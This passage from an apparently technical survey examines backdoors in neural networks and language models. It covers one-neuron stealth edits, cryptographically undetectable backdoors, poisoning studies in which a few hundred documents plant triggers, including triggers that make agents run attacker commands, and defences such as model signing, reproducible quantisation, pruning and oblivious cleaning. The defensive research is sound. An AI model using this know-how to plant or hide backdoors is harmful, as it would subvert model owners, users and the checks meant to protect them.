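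A recent implementation gives the objection some practical support. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the CLWE construction with ordinary scientific software. In their main test, the backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key changed 86.9% of its answers, and 99.8% after an adjustment to the parameters. A random key changed 48.9%. With only two possible answers, a change rate this close to 50% means that a random shift made the new answer almost unrelated to the old one. If different random shifts act independently, anyone could change a given answer with a probability of about 88% by trying three of them, even without the key. The key's owner needs only one attempt, which matters if each attempt is costly or conspicuous.

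Collins and colleagues ran statistical tests on weights and outputs, and none found a significant difference between clean and backdoored models. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, they compared two clean models and again found no difference. This shows only that the tests do not produce false positives, not that they would detect a real backdoor. The models had at most 128 input dimensions, and Collins and colleagues point out that nobody has shown CLWE to be hard at such sizes. They did not try detectors that adapt their queries to earlier answers. They also warn that reusing one key could leave a recognisable pattern in stored inputs, even if nothing can be detected in the model itself.

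### One-neuron edits and language models

A one-neuron stealth edit comes closest to black-box undetectability. The attacker adds a ReLU neuron with a randomly drawn trigger. Until a query activates the neuron, every answer is identical to the clean model's, so earlier answers don't help a tester choose the next query. The bound of N · 2^(−(1+n)/2) for N test prompts, where n is the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers, therefore holds even if the tester adapts each query, and it requires no unproven assumption. However, the protection depends on the model's geometry, whereas an attacker who uses signatures can increase it by choosing a longer key. Smooth activation functions and the loss of an overwritten neuron can also cause small differences that a tester with the original model might measure.

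No comparable guarantee keeps the edit hidden from someone who reads the weights. The white-box proofs rely on the hidden signal being weak compared with the randomness around it, but a sharp detector neuron concentrates a strong signal in one place. Adding enough noise to hide that signal would probably ruin the model.

For language models, the existing proofs either rely on impractical techniques or give weaker guarantees. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) achieves white-box undetectability with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of making programs unreadable. This method is still far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the proof requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits too. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions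 into a transformer's weights so that no efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this design is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might recognise that the model contains a backdoor without being able to trigger it. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their own method would work for text, where an attacker can't adjust an input by tiny amounts.

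Backdoors planted through poisoned training data are harder to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples is enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

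This result does not extend to stealth edits, because an attacker who writes directly to the weights does not need the model to learn anything. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, but a defender facing a single hidden prompt has none.

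## What can defenders do without finding the trigger?

A planted neuron changes the model file, so an owner with a record of the untouched file can detect the attack without knowing the trigger. If the model contained the backdoor when it arrived, the owner has no such record. The remaining options are to leave less room for planted neurons or to use the model in a way that stops a trigger from working.

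### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 256 binary digits. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. Replacing a neuron in GPT-J alters only about 8,000 of its six billion weights, but comparing hashes detects this as reliably as a change to all of them. High dimension doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't involve running the model. Tyukin and colleagues suggest computing hashes continually while the model is in use, so that the owner also notices changes made after the download.

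An intruder who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures address this problem because only the publisher has the private key needed to make them, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signature file lists every file in a release with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The user's computer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

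*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights. An attacker can then change the unsigned templates and wrapper code, which also affect how the model behaves. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use prevents that attack.

Adoption of model signing has begun but is far from complete. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the signing format. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (July 2026), working group leader Mihai Maruseac said version 1.1 had come out around October 2025 and version 1.2 would follow soon. Version 2 is meant to combine several signed statements in one file, such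 as a statement that one model is a quantised copy of another. Maruseac said more model hubs still had to adopt signing, and so did frameworks such as PyTorch, which could refuse to load a model that fails the check.

A valid signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since. If the maker planted a backdoor before signing, the signature will still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. It recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Two signatures would reveal changes made between them, but not changes made before the first. Because a signature identifies the signer, users can stop trusting that party if a backdoor is discovered.

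### Checking a quantised copy

The developer's signature does not cover a quantised copy, which is often made by someone else. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest quantiser can add a backdoor and validly sign the result. To rule this out, a user has to repeat the quantisation from the signed original and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded everything needed for such a check. The format has no field for the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings, which can affect how the program rounds weights. The researchers still reproduced seven of eight files from four of the repositories exactly, after supplying a missing compiler setting and, where necessary, the missing recipe for quantising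 each part of the model. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

An approximate match is weaker evidence. In Liu and Tsai's tests, harmless differences between computers could hide random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit. A one-neuron edit changes a far smaller share of the weights, although its large weights might stand out. Even an exact match proves only that whoever quantised the model did not tamper with it. If the original weights contain a backdoor, repeating the quantisation reproduces it.

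### Fewer spare neurons and fewer dimensions

An owner can also make a model less vulnerable to stealth attacks before releasing it. Tyukin and colleagues propose removing redundant neurons, narrowing the layers, lowering the dimension of the representation space and making triggers harder to find. They based these proposals on their theorems and attack experiments, but did not test them as defences or measure their effect on accuracy.

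Their evidence of redundancy comes from the CIFAR-10 network. For 85 of the 128 neurons in the layer they examined, removing that neuron alone changed none of the answers on the owner's secret set of 1,000 training images. Removing one of the other 43 changed less than 3% of the answers, and usually less than 1%. An attacker who wants to overwrite a neuron therefore has many to choose from. In the MNIST networks with 100 or 400 neurons in the attacked layer, an owner who tolerated changes to 0.3% of the answers would never have noticed the loss of the most expendable neuron.

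An owner may not be able to remove all 85 neurons together, because two neurons may carry the same information, in which case the network can lose either one but not both. A neuron that makes no difference to 1,000 training images may still matter for rarer inputs. Pruning, the removal of neurons or weights, also only makes it harder to replace a neuron unnoticed. An attacker who can change the network's structure can add one instead.

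Pruning also affects corrections. The method of Sutton and colleagues writes a correction into a nearly redundant neuron, so an owner who has pruned those neurons must add new ones. If the owner prunes after making corrections, the correction neurons look redundant because they are inactive on ordinary inputs. Deleting inactive neurons would remove them along with an attacker's trigger, unless the owner has a list of neurons to keep.

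To narrow the layers, Tyukin and colleagues suggest converting a trained network into an equivalent one with more layers but fewer neurons in each. An exact conversion would preserve accuracy, but one that discards information might not. By Sutton and colleagues' theorems, reducing the intrinsic dimension from 40 to 20 would lower an attacker's guaranteed minimum chance of escaping detection by 10,000 test prompts from 99.3% to zero. It would also make corrections less selective, raising the upper limit on each one's false activations from less than one per million prompts to about 690 per million. In the pedestrian experiments, one neuron could cancel many false alarms cleanly only if enough dimensions remained.

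Attacks can also succeed without a guarantee, as many did in the image experiments. On MNIST, a larger change to the trigger made up for the lost directions. A wide layer with few active neurons is no substitute for a narrow one, because a trigger that varies in only a few directions can work well if the test data spread through many.

The last proposal is to make the search for triggers harder by disguising or randomising the slopes that guide it. This interferes least with corrections, because the owner already has the input that caused the error and doesn't need to search for one. However, Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that disguising slopes does not always stop an attacker. It also does nothing against the random text triggers of Sutton and colleagues, which require no search.

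### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

None of these measures protects a user if the model's maker is the attacker. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, but a user can sometimes remove them anyway. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

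They start from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 7 + 5 indirectly, you can pick a random number, such as 60, and use the program to compute 7 + 60 = 67 and 5 − 60 = −55, which becomes 45 because the program counts in a cycle of 100. You then use it to compute 67 + 45 = 112, which becomes 12. Each of the three steps fails 15% of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error extremely unlikely, even if 7 + 5 is one of the inputs the program gets wrong.

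The guarantee for machine learning is that the cleaned model behaves practically like one chosen without any reference to the suspect model. It can still make ordinary mistakes, but the attacker has almost no influence over where they occur. The method only needs to query the suspect model, and it requires two conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on average. The user can check this with a modest number of random labelled examples.
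- The correct answers must follow a pattern of a suitable kind. This is an assumption about the task, and the user generally has to take it on trust.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of pattern. The first applies to inputs that are lists of yes-or-no values, with all lists equally likely. The correct answer must be close to a weighted sum of parity terms, each of which depends on whether the number of yeses in certain positions is odd or even, and no weight may be very small. Shallow decision trees are one example. If a backdoor leaves average accuracy high, the user can still find all of these terms by querying the suspect model. The user then estimates their weights from independent data to build a complete clean model.

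The second kind is a linear function of n real numbers. To get a safe answer for an input x, the user picks two random inputs that lie on a line with x. The user runs the suspect model on both, draws a straight line through the two answers and finds the line's value at x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. Each random input, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, so it will probably miss any trigger.

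In high dimensions, the user needs to choose these inputs carefully. Suppose x is the centre of an n-dimensional ball and the user picks the second input evenly along the line from the centre to the surface. Half of these inputs would lie within half the radius, a region that holds only a fraction 2^−n of the volume. An attacker could corrupt that region with practically no effect on average accuracy. The correct procedure therefore favours points near the surface.

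This method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, small errors grow when the user extends the line to x. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the right value only if the suspect model and the true answers are within δ/(20n) of a linear function for most inputs. With 784 inputs and δ = 0.1, that is about six millionths. A refined version reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9, provided the noise in the true answers is not adversarial. For polynomials of degree d, the third kind, the factor grows roughly as n^d.

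Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions in ordinary language fits any of these patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models. Their threat model does fit hidden triggers, because the attacker can choose the input. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the attacker chooses the task and the input is random.

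Randomised smoothing, a more familiar technique, runs the model on many slight variations of an input and combines the answers. It can protect against adversarial examples, but Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it fails against backdoors because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of the trigger, so all the variations give the same bad answer. Defenders can also block known triggers, but Kaneko points out that an attacker whose backdoor accepts many triggers can keep producing new ones.

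### Fine-tuning, pruning and noise

Owners of ordinary image and language models have to rely on rougher methods, such as fine-tuning the model on clean data in the hope that it unlearns the backdoor. But training adjusts a ReLU neuron only in response to inputs that activate it, so a detector neuron that none of the clean data activates keeps its weights, apart from any shrinkage applied to all weights. Fine-tuning can still disable the trigger by changing earlier layers. With Sutton and colleagues' settings, the detector stops responding if the trigger's feature vector turns by more than 5.7 degrees.

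The available evidence suggests that fine-tuning and pruning may not remove a planted neuron. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* reports that its protective detector neurons survived fine-tuning and standard pruning in image models, and an attacker's neuron could work in the same way. BadEdit, which does not rely on a single detector neuron, also left backdoors that mostly survived further training.

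*Staining and locking* supports its fine-tuning result with a theorem that covers only part of the claim. The theorem assumes that fine-tuning changes the detector's response to ordinary inputs by at most a small amount, and concludes that false alarms remain rare. For the trigger to keep working, the detector's response to the trigger must also change very little, but the assumption doesn't cover this because the trigger is not an ordinary input.

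Standard pruning deletes small weights, but a detector neuron often has large ones. Pruning neurons that never respond to clean data is more promising, and the researchers concede that it could remove a silent detector. They also describe how an attacker could prevent this by adding the detector's weights to those of a neuron the model needs. That neuron still does its normal work, so removing it damages the model.

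Random noise disables the detector much more effectively when the owner adds it to the feature vector than to the weights. In the earlier estimate of a language model edit, feature vectors have length 64 and ordinary weights are about 0.02. Adding random noise of 0.02 to each incoming weight in the edited layer would probably ruin the model, because the noise is as large as the weights themselves. But it would change the detector's weighted sum by only about 0.02 × 64 ≈ 1.3, compared with a response of 50 to the trigger. In high dimensions, noise added to the feature vector is almost at right angles to it, so noise only slightly more than 10% as long as the vector turns it by more than 5.7 degrees and switches the detector off.

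For text, the owner could get a similar effect by rewording every prompt or adding typing errors before the model reads it. The earlier results on misspelt prompts suggest this could work, but Sutton and colleagues did not test it as a defence. Changing the prompts would do little against a trigger that works in many prompts if the trigger survived the changes. Like noise in the feature vectors, it would also disable the owner's single-prompt corrections. The owner could avoid this by first checking the original wording against a list of known corrections.

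### Detector neurons that protect a model

A model's owner can also plant a hidden trigger to protect it. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* describes two methods. A stain marks a model as the owner's, and a lock makes a copy perform badly unless each image contains a secret patch.

A stain consists of a neuron with random weights and a secret image optimised to activate it. In high dimensions, natural images are unlikely to activate the neuron. The owner can connect the neuron so that the model gives the secret image an unnatural label. Anyone who can query a suspected copy can then test for the stain without seeing the weights. The method needs no training data, so a company could give every client a differently stained copy of the same model.

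A lock adds a second component, the disruptor. In the simplest version, the final layer's thresholds b, one for each class, are replaced with random numbers r. If the detector sends a signal g when it sees the patch, the owner gives that signal the outgoing weights (b − r)/g. The result is

with the patch: r + g · (b − r)/g = b

without the patch: r + 0 = r.

The patch restores the original thresholds. Without it, random thresholds distort the answers. The patch sits in a corner of the image, so the network needs a channel that carries the signal to the disruptor. For models that locate objects, the researchers use a block that averages over the whole image. Choosing where to put the detector involves a compromise, because early layers can have too few dimensions for reliable detection, while later layers need a larger patch, which covers more of the image.

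Two theorems limit false alarms. The first averages over random choices of the detector. If V is the total variance of the feature vectors, μ their average, d the number of dimensions and Δ the alarm threshold, the probability of a false alarm is at most about

V / (d(Δ − |μ|)²).

With V = 100, Δ − |μ| = 10 and d = 1,000, the bound is 0.1%. It falls only in proportion to 1/d, much more slowly than the exponential bounds of the separation theorems, but it requires no assumptions about the data distribution beyond its mean and variance.

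The second theorem applies to a particular detector and uses test data. If none of 2,000 independent inputs causes a false alarm, the limit is about 4.3%, falling to about 0.23% with a million inputs. These figures assume a reasonably representative sample. They are cautious because the theorem has to hold for any distribution of responses.

The researchers tested stains and locks on two image classifiers and two object detectors, and extended the methods to image generators and vision transformers. Stains barely affected performance in most cases. In one transformer, Swin-b, average accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points, with a drop of 1.4 points in the worst layer. Unlocked models performed close to the originals. The object detector Faster-RCNN differed most, apparently because the patch did not fully switch off the disruptor.

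A stain is weak proof of ownership by itself, because a thief who can edit the weights can add another stain and claim the model too. The ownership proof of Bogdanov and colleagues rules out such forgeries, but only for a narrow class of models. The owner of a stained model could deposit a dated hash of the secret image before releasing the model, which would at least show whose stain came first.

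Deleting a lock's detector does not help a thief, because the disruptor stays on. But the simplest lock scrambles only one number per class, and someone with labelled images might relearn those numbers. The researchers recommend combining several detectors and disruptors to make this harder. A leaked patch also defeats the lock, though the owner can issue a new one without retraining.

High dimension makes it easy to give each client a different key. The probability that two random detectors in d dimensions have an inner product above t is less than e^(−dt²/2). For detectors with 4,608 weights and t = 0.1, this is about one in ten billion. 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs, so the probability that any two of their detectors are even this similar is below 0.005%.

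## Who gains more as dimension grows?

An owner's correction and an attacker's trigger both become more selective when feature vectors spread out in more dimensions. This selectivity depends on the vectors' intrinsic dimension, which can stay the same while the number of coordinates grows. Before asking which side gains more, we need to know whether larger models have feature vectors with higher intrinsic dimension.

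### Does intrinsic dimension grow with model size?

Sutton and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension across the layers of three language models. They took 20,000 Wikipedia texts, cut each off after 2 to 100 tokens, and recorded the feature vector of the last token. The estimates were low in early layers and highest about halfway through the models. The intrinsic dimension n of the layer that held 10,000 corrections in each model can also be calculated from the published limits on false activations, by solving P = 2^(−(1+n)/2) for n.

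| Model | Coordinates | Intrinsic dimension, Wikipedia text | Intrinsic dimension, MCF statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 4,096 | 17 | 16 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 2,048 | 21 | 14 |

Mamba is the smallest model and has half as many coordinates as the others, but it has the highest value on Wikipedia text and the lowest on MCF, the collection of short factual statements. Three models with different designs and training data are too few to show a trend with size.

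Comparisons within one family of models are more informative. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured two kinds of dimension in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that account for 99% of the variation in the feature vectors, and it grew in proportion to the number of coordinates. The manifold dimension is the number of quantities needed to specify a position on the curved surface where the vectors lie, and it stayed around ten in models of every size.

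Other studies also found low manifold dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose feature vectors have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates, with no clear dependence on model size. Better-performing Llama models tended to have lower manifold dimensions in the last layer.

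Widening feed-forward layers seems to add mostly faint directions. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports growth rates for a model with 130 million parameters. At those rates, doubling the width roughly doubles a measure that gives weight to faint directions, but raises the participation ratio, which counts mainly the strong directions, by only about 50%. The participation ratio is more relevant to separation. If feature vectors are normally distributed around the origin with participation ratio r, the inner product of two of them is typically about 1/√r of their squared length, so faint directions do little to separate them.

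### Why these measurements are hard to compare

Manifold dimension differs from the intrinsic dimension in the selectivity theorem. Consider a closed curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 1000t, sin 1000t, rescaled to length 1. Its manifold dimension is 1, because the single number t specifies a point. But the curve spans 2,000 dimensions, and two random points on it are usually almost at right angles. With the safety margin from Sutton and colleagues' experiments, its intrinsic dimension is about 12, compared with about 3 for an ordinary circle. Larger models' feature vectors may therefore still be easier to separate even if manifold dimension stays constant. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) likewise warns that the common measures of dimension capture different properties and need not agree.

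The estimates of manifold dimension are doubtful. Most methods infer it from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that such methods give values far too low when the true dimension is high. They also prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next in ordinary networks. Published estimates usually rise in the early layers, so they must be tracking something else. This objection doesn't apply to Sutton and colleagues' measure, which counts how often pairs fail the separation test. A layer can reduce that count by moving points further apart, without adding dimensions to the surface they lie on.

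The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of prompts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built eleven sets of 10,000 texts and varied the number of different nouns that ended the texts in a set, from one to 10,000. The estimated dimension changed with the number of nouns, and the direction of the change depended on how many neighbours the method used. In ordinary text, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but prepositions had the higher dimension when the researchers used 25 different words of each kind equally often.

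Osman and colleagues also found that in early and middle layers, nearly all of a feature vector's closest neighbours came from texts that ended in the same word. A single-prompt edit reads the feature vector of the last token, so the prompts most likely to trigger it by mistake may be those that end in the same word as the edited prompt. A correction could therefore look more selective on a varied test set than it is in a service where many questions end in the same word.

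The largest models in these studies have about 12 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and outsiders can't read their feature vectors. Their intrinsic dimension could be close to 20 or much higher.

### The case for symmetry

Sutton and colleagues argue that a more editable model is also more vulnerable, because the same formula, 2^(−(1+n)/2), limits false activations for both corrections and random triggers. Editors and attackers can both choose the layer where n is highest. The normalisation steps that make corrections selective also make attacks selective.

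Sutton and colleagues suggest that training influences intrinsic dimension. A developer who found a way to raise it, so that corrections would interfere less with other answers, would also make triggers harder to find.

However, the two limits refer to different sets of feature vectors. For a correction, n describes the prompts that users send, which the owner can't control, while for a random trigger it describes the variants from which the attacker draws. The same model can therefore have a low n for one and a high n for the other. Both results are only upper limits, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't protect a model.

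### Choosing a trigger and correcting many errors

An attacker can look for a trigger in a sparsely populated part of representation space, but an owner has to correct errors wherever they occur. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's prompts are nearly identical questions about refunds, whose feature vectors form one tight cluster, and that all other prompts are easy to separate. Two random prompts both come from the cluster with probability 0.01², which gives an intrinsic dimension of about 12. A correction to one refund question affects all of them, or 1% of the traffic. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger outside the cluster.

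This advantage shrinks as dimension grows. If the cluster held only 0.01% of the prompts, the intrinsic dimension would be about 26, and even the worst-placed correction would affect only one prompt in 10,000. The attacker would gain almost nothing from the change, because good triggers were already available.

The number of edits also matters, because an attacker may need only one trigger while an owner may have thousands of errors to correct. By the union bound, the joint limit for K corrections is K times the limit for one.

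| Intrinsic dimension n | Limit for one trigger | Joint limit for 1,000 corrections | Corrections possible with a joint limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00069 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 30 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.022 | 463 |
| 40 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00067 | about 14,800 |
| 50 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 475,000 |

At n = 30, a thousand corrections have a joint limit of 2.2%, compared with 0.0022% for a single trigger. An owner making a thousand corrections needs about 20 more dimensions to match the attacker's guarantee for one trigger. But the last column grows by a factor of 32 for every ten added dimensions, so owners with many errors have more to gain from higher dimension than an attacker who needs only one trigger. An attacker who wanted a thousand triggers would face the same joint limit as the owner.

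In practice, this disadvantage is much smaller than the limits suggest, because Sutton and colleagues' blocks of 10,000 corrections hardly ever responded to other prompts. Today's models may therefore already have enough dimensions for as many single-prompt corrections as most owners would want.

### Searching for a trigger or comparing files

The attacker's clearest advantage is that the defender doesn't know where to look. Adding dimensions makes random testing less likely to find the trigger, without making the attacker's task harder.

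This gap between the attacker's effort and the defender's grows exponentially with dimension, but it may already be too wide for random testing to be useful. In Sutton and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, varied texts never activated a detector. More dimensions would make random testing even less likely to activate one.

Dimension has a weaker effect on a defender who reads the weights. The combined length of a detector's incoming weights shrinks only with the square root of the number of coordinates. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the earlier estimate puts this length at about 120 times that of an ordinary neuron. If the length for ordinary neurons stayed the same, the ratio would still be about 60 with 16,384 coordinates, and increasing width alone would not bring the detector down to the ordinary length until the model had about 59 million.

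Higher intrinsic dimension can help the attacker more here, because it makes a looser threshold practical. A looser threshold allows smaller weights, which make the neuron less conspicuous, but in the models that Sutton and colleagues tested it left little guarantee against false activations. If feature vectors were spread more widely, an attacker could use the less conspicuous neuron and still expect no false activations.

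A defender with a trusted copy of the model can compare hashes instead of searching, which works as well in 20,000 dimensions as in 20. An owner who makes corrections has to record a new hash after each one, or the comparison can't distinguish the owner's changes from an intruder's.

### Spare capacity

Some evidence about larger models doesn't depend on separating single points. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. Their answer depends on memorisation capacity, the number of separate groups of abnormal inputs that a type of classifier can label in any way while still labelling every normal input correctly.

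For example, suppose every normal input has the form (x₁, 0), with x₁ between −1 and 1, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. An attacker adds training examples with the second coordinate set to 2 and labels them all negative. A classifier that takes the sign of x₁ − x₂ then fits all the training data. It labels every normal input correctly, but it labels any input with the trigger x₂ = 2 negative.

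Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor of this general kind exists if the memorisation capacity is above zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes the same theory, in which a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once and a capacity of zero allows none. The definition doesn't distinguish harmful labels from helpful ones, so an owner could use the same spare capacity to store corrections for rare inputs.

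For linear classifiers, the attacker doesn't even need to know which directions the data leave unused. If normal inputs lie in a flat subspace with s dimensions inside a space with d dimensions, only a fraction s/d of a random direction's squared length falls inside the subspace, on average. With s = 20 and d = 4,096, that is 0.5%. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works as a trigger once d exceeds a constant times

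s · log(s/p) / γ²,

where p is the permitted probability of failure and γ is the distance between the normal inputs and the boundary that separates the classes.

Under the separation theorems, a stealth attack on one prompt is easier when the data spread through many dimensions, whereas this theorem's poisoning attack is easier when the data leave many dimensions empty. A wider model with the same intrinsic dimension might therefore be easier to poison but no easier to edit. However, s is a linear dimension, and Lee and colleagues found that the linear dimension of language models grows in proportion to their width. If so, wider models may not have a larger share of unused directions.

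The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success does not depend on the amount of clean data, but for linear classifiers it rises roughly in proportion to the dimension d. The theory therefore also gives little support to the idea that poisoning gets easier as dimension grows. Manoj and Blum also show that a learner can sometimes detect the poisoning. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than γ and there are enough poisoned examples, no classifier can fit them and still keep the original distance from all the data.

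Seddik and Seddik reach a similar conclusion with an exactly solvable model of a single neuron that can respond to the square of a feature. If the feature is fixed before training, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the training data by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron learns the feature from the data, a trigger about three times as strong is enough. Dimension matters in this model only through quantities such as how well the feature lines up with the trigger. A fixed random feature lines up less well as dimension grows, so without feature learning, higher dimension would make the attack harder.

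### Poisoning models of different sizes

Experiments with language models show the effect of model size more directly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger. It succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

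Larger models in this experiment also received more clean text, which might have diluted the poison and offset their ability to learn from fewer examples. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

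In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harder behaviour, in which the trigger makes an AI agent run a command the attacker chose. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each model a full course of clean training as an agent. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

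| Model size | Trigger is an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three sizes had the same training text, so this is better evidence that size itself helps the attacker. It also shows that some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20% at the full dose in the matching run. Hu and colleagues did only one training run at the lower dose and did not test models as large as those leading companies use.

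In fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that in 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. That comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger model had one to three runs for each number of poisoned examples.

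Together, these experiments are good evidence that poisoning gets no harder as models grow to 13 billion parameters, and some evidence that it gets easier. They don't show that dimension is the reason, because larger models also have more layers and parameters, not just wider feature vectors, and they learn more from each example. None of the experiments measured intrinsic dimension. A more direct test would be to train models with equal numbers of parameters but different widths on the same text, measure their intrinsic dimension, and compare how well corrections and attacks work in each.

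### Three situations

Who benefits from higher intrinsic dimension depends on who made the change and what the other side can check.

| Situation | Effect of higher intrinsic dimension | What else matters | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with a model after release | Random tests are even less likely to find the trigger | Whether the user has a trusted original or its hash | The defender with an original, and usually the attacker without one |
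| The trainer is malicious | Random tests are less likely to find the trigger, and the neuron can be less conspicuous | No clean original may exist, and the trainer controls the data and the design | The attacker |
| An owner corrects known errors | More corrections fit without disturbing other answers | Whether each correction also has to cover rewordings and consequences | The owner, for exact prompts |

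A malicious trainer benefits most, because the defender can't compare files or rely on random tests. Such a trainer can also use methods that don't depend on intrinsic dimension, including some that become provably harder to detect as layers widen.

Higher dimension makes an owner's corrections more selective, but it doesn't help the owner remove someone else's trigger. The owner has to find the trigger first, and then one more detector neuron can cancel its effect without changing other answers.
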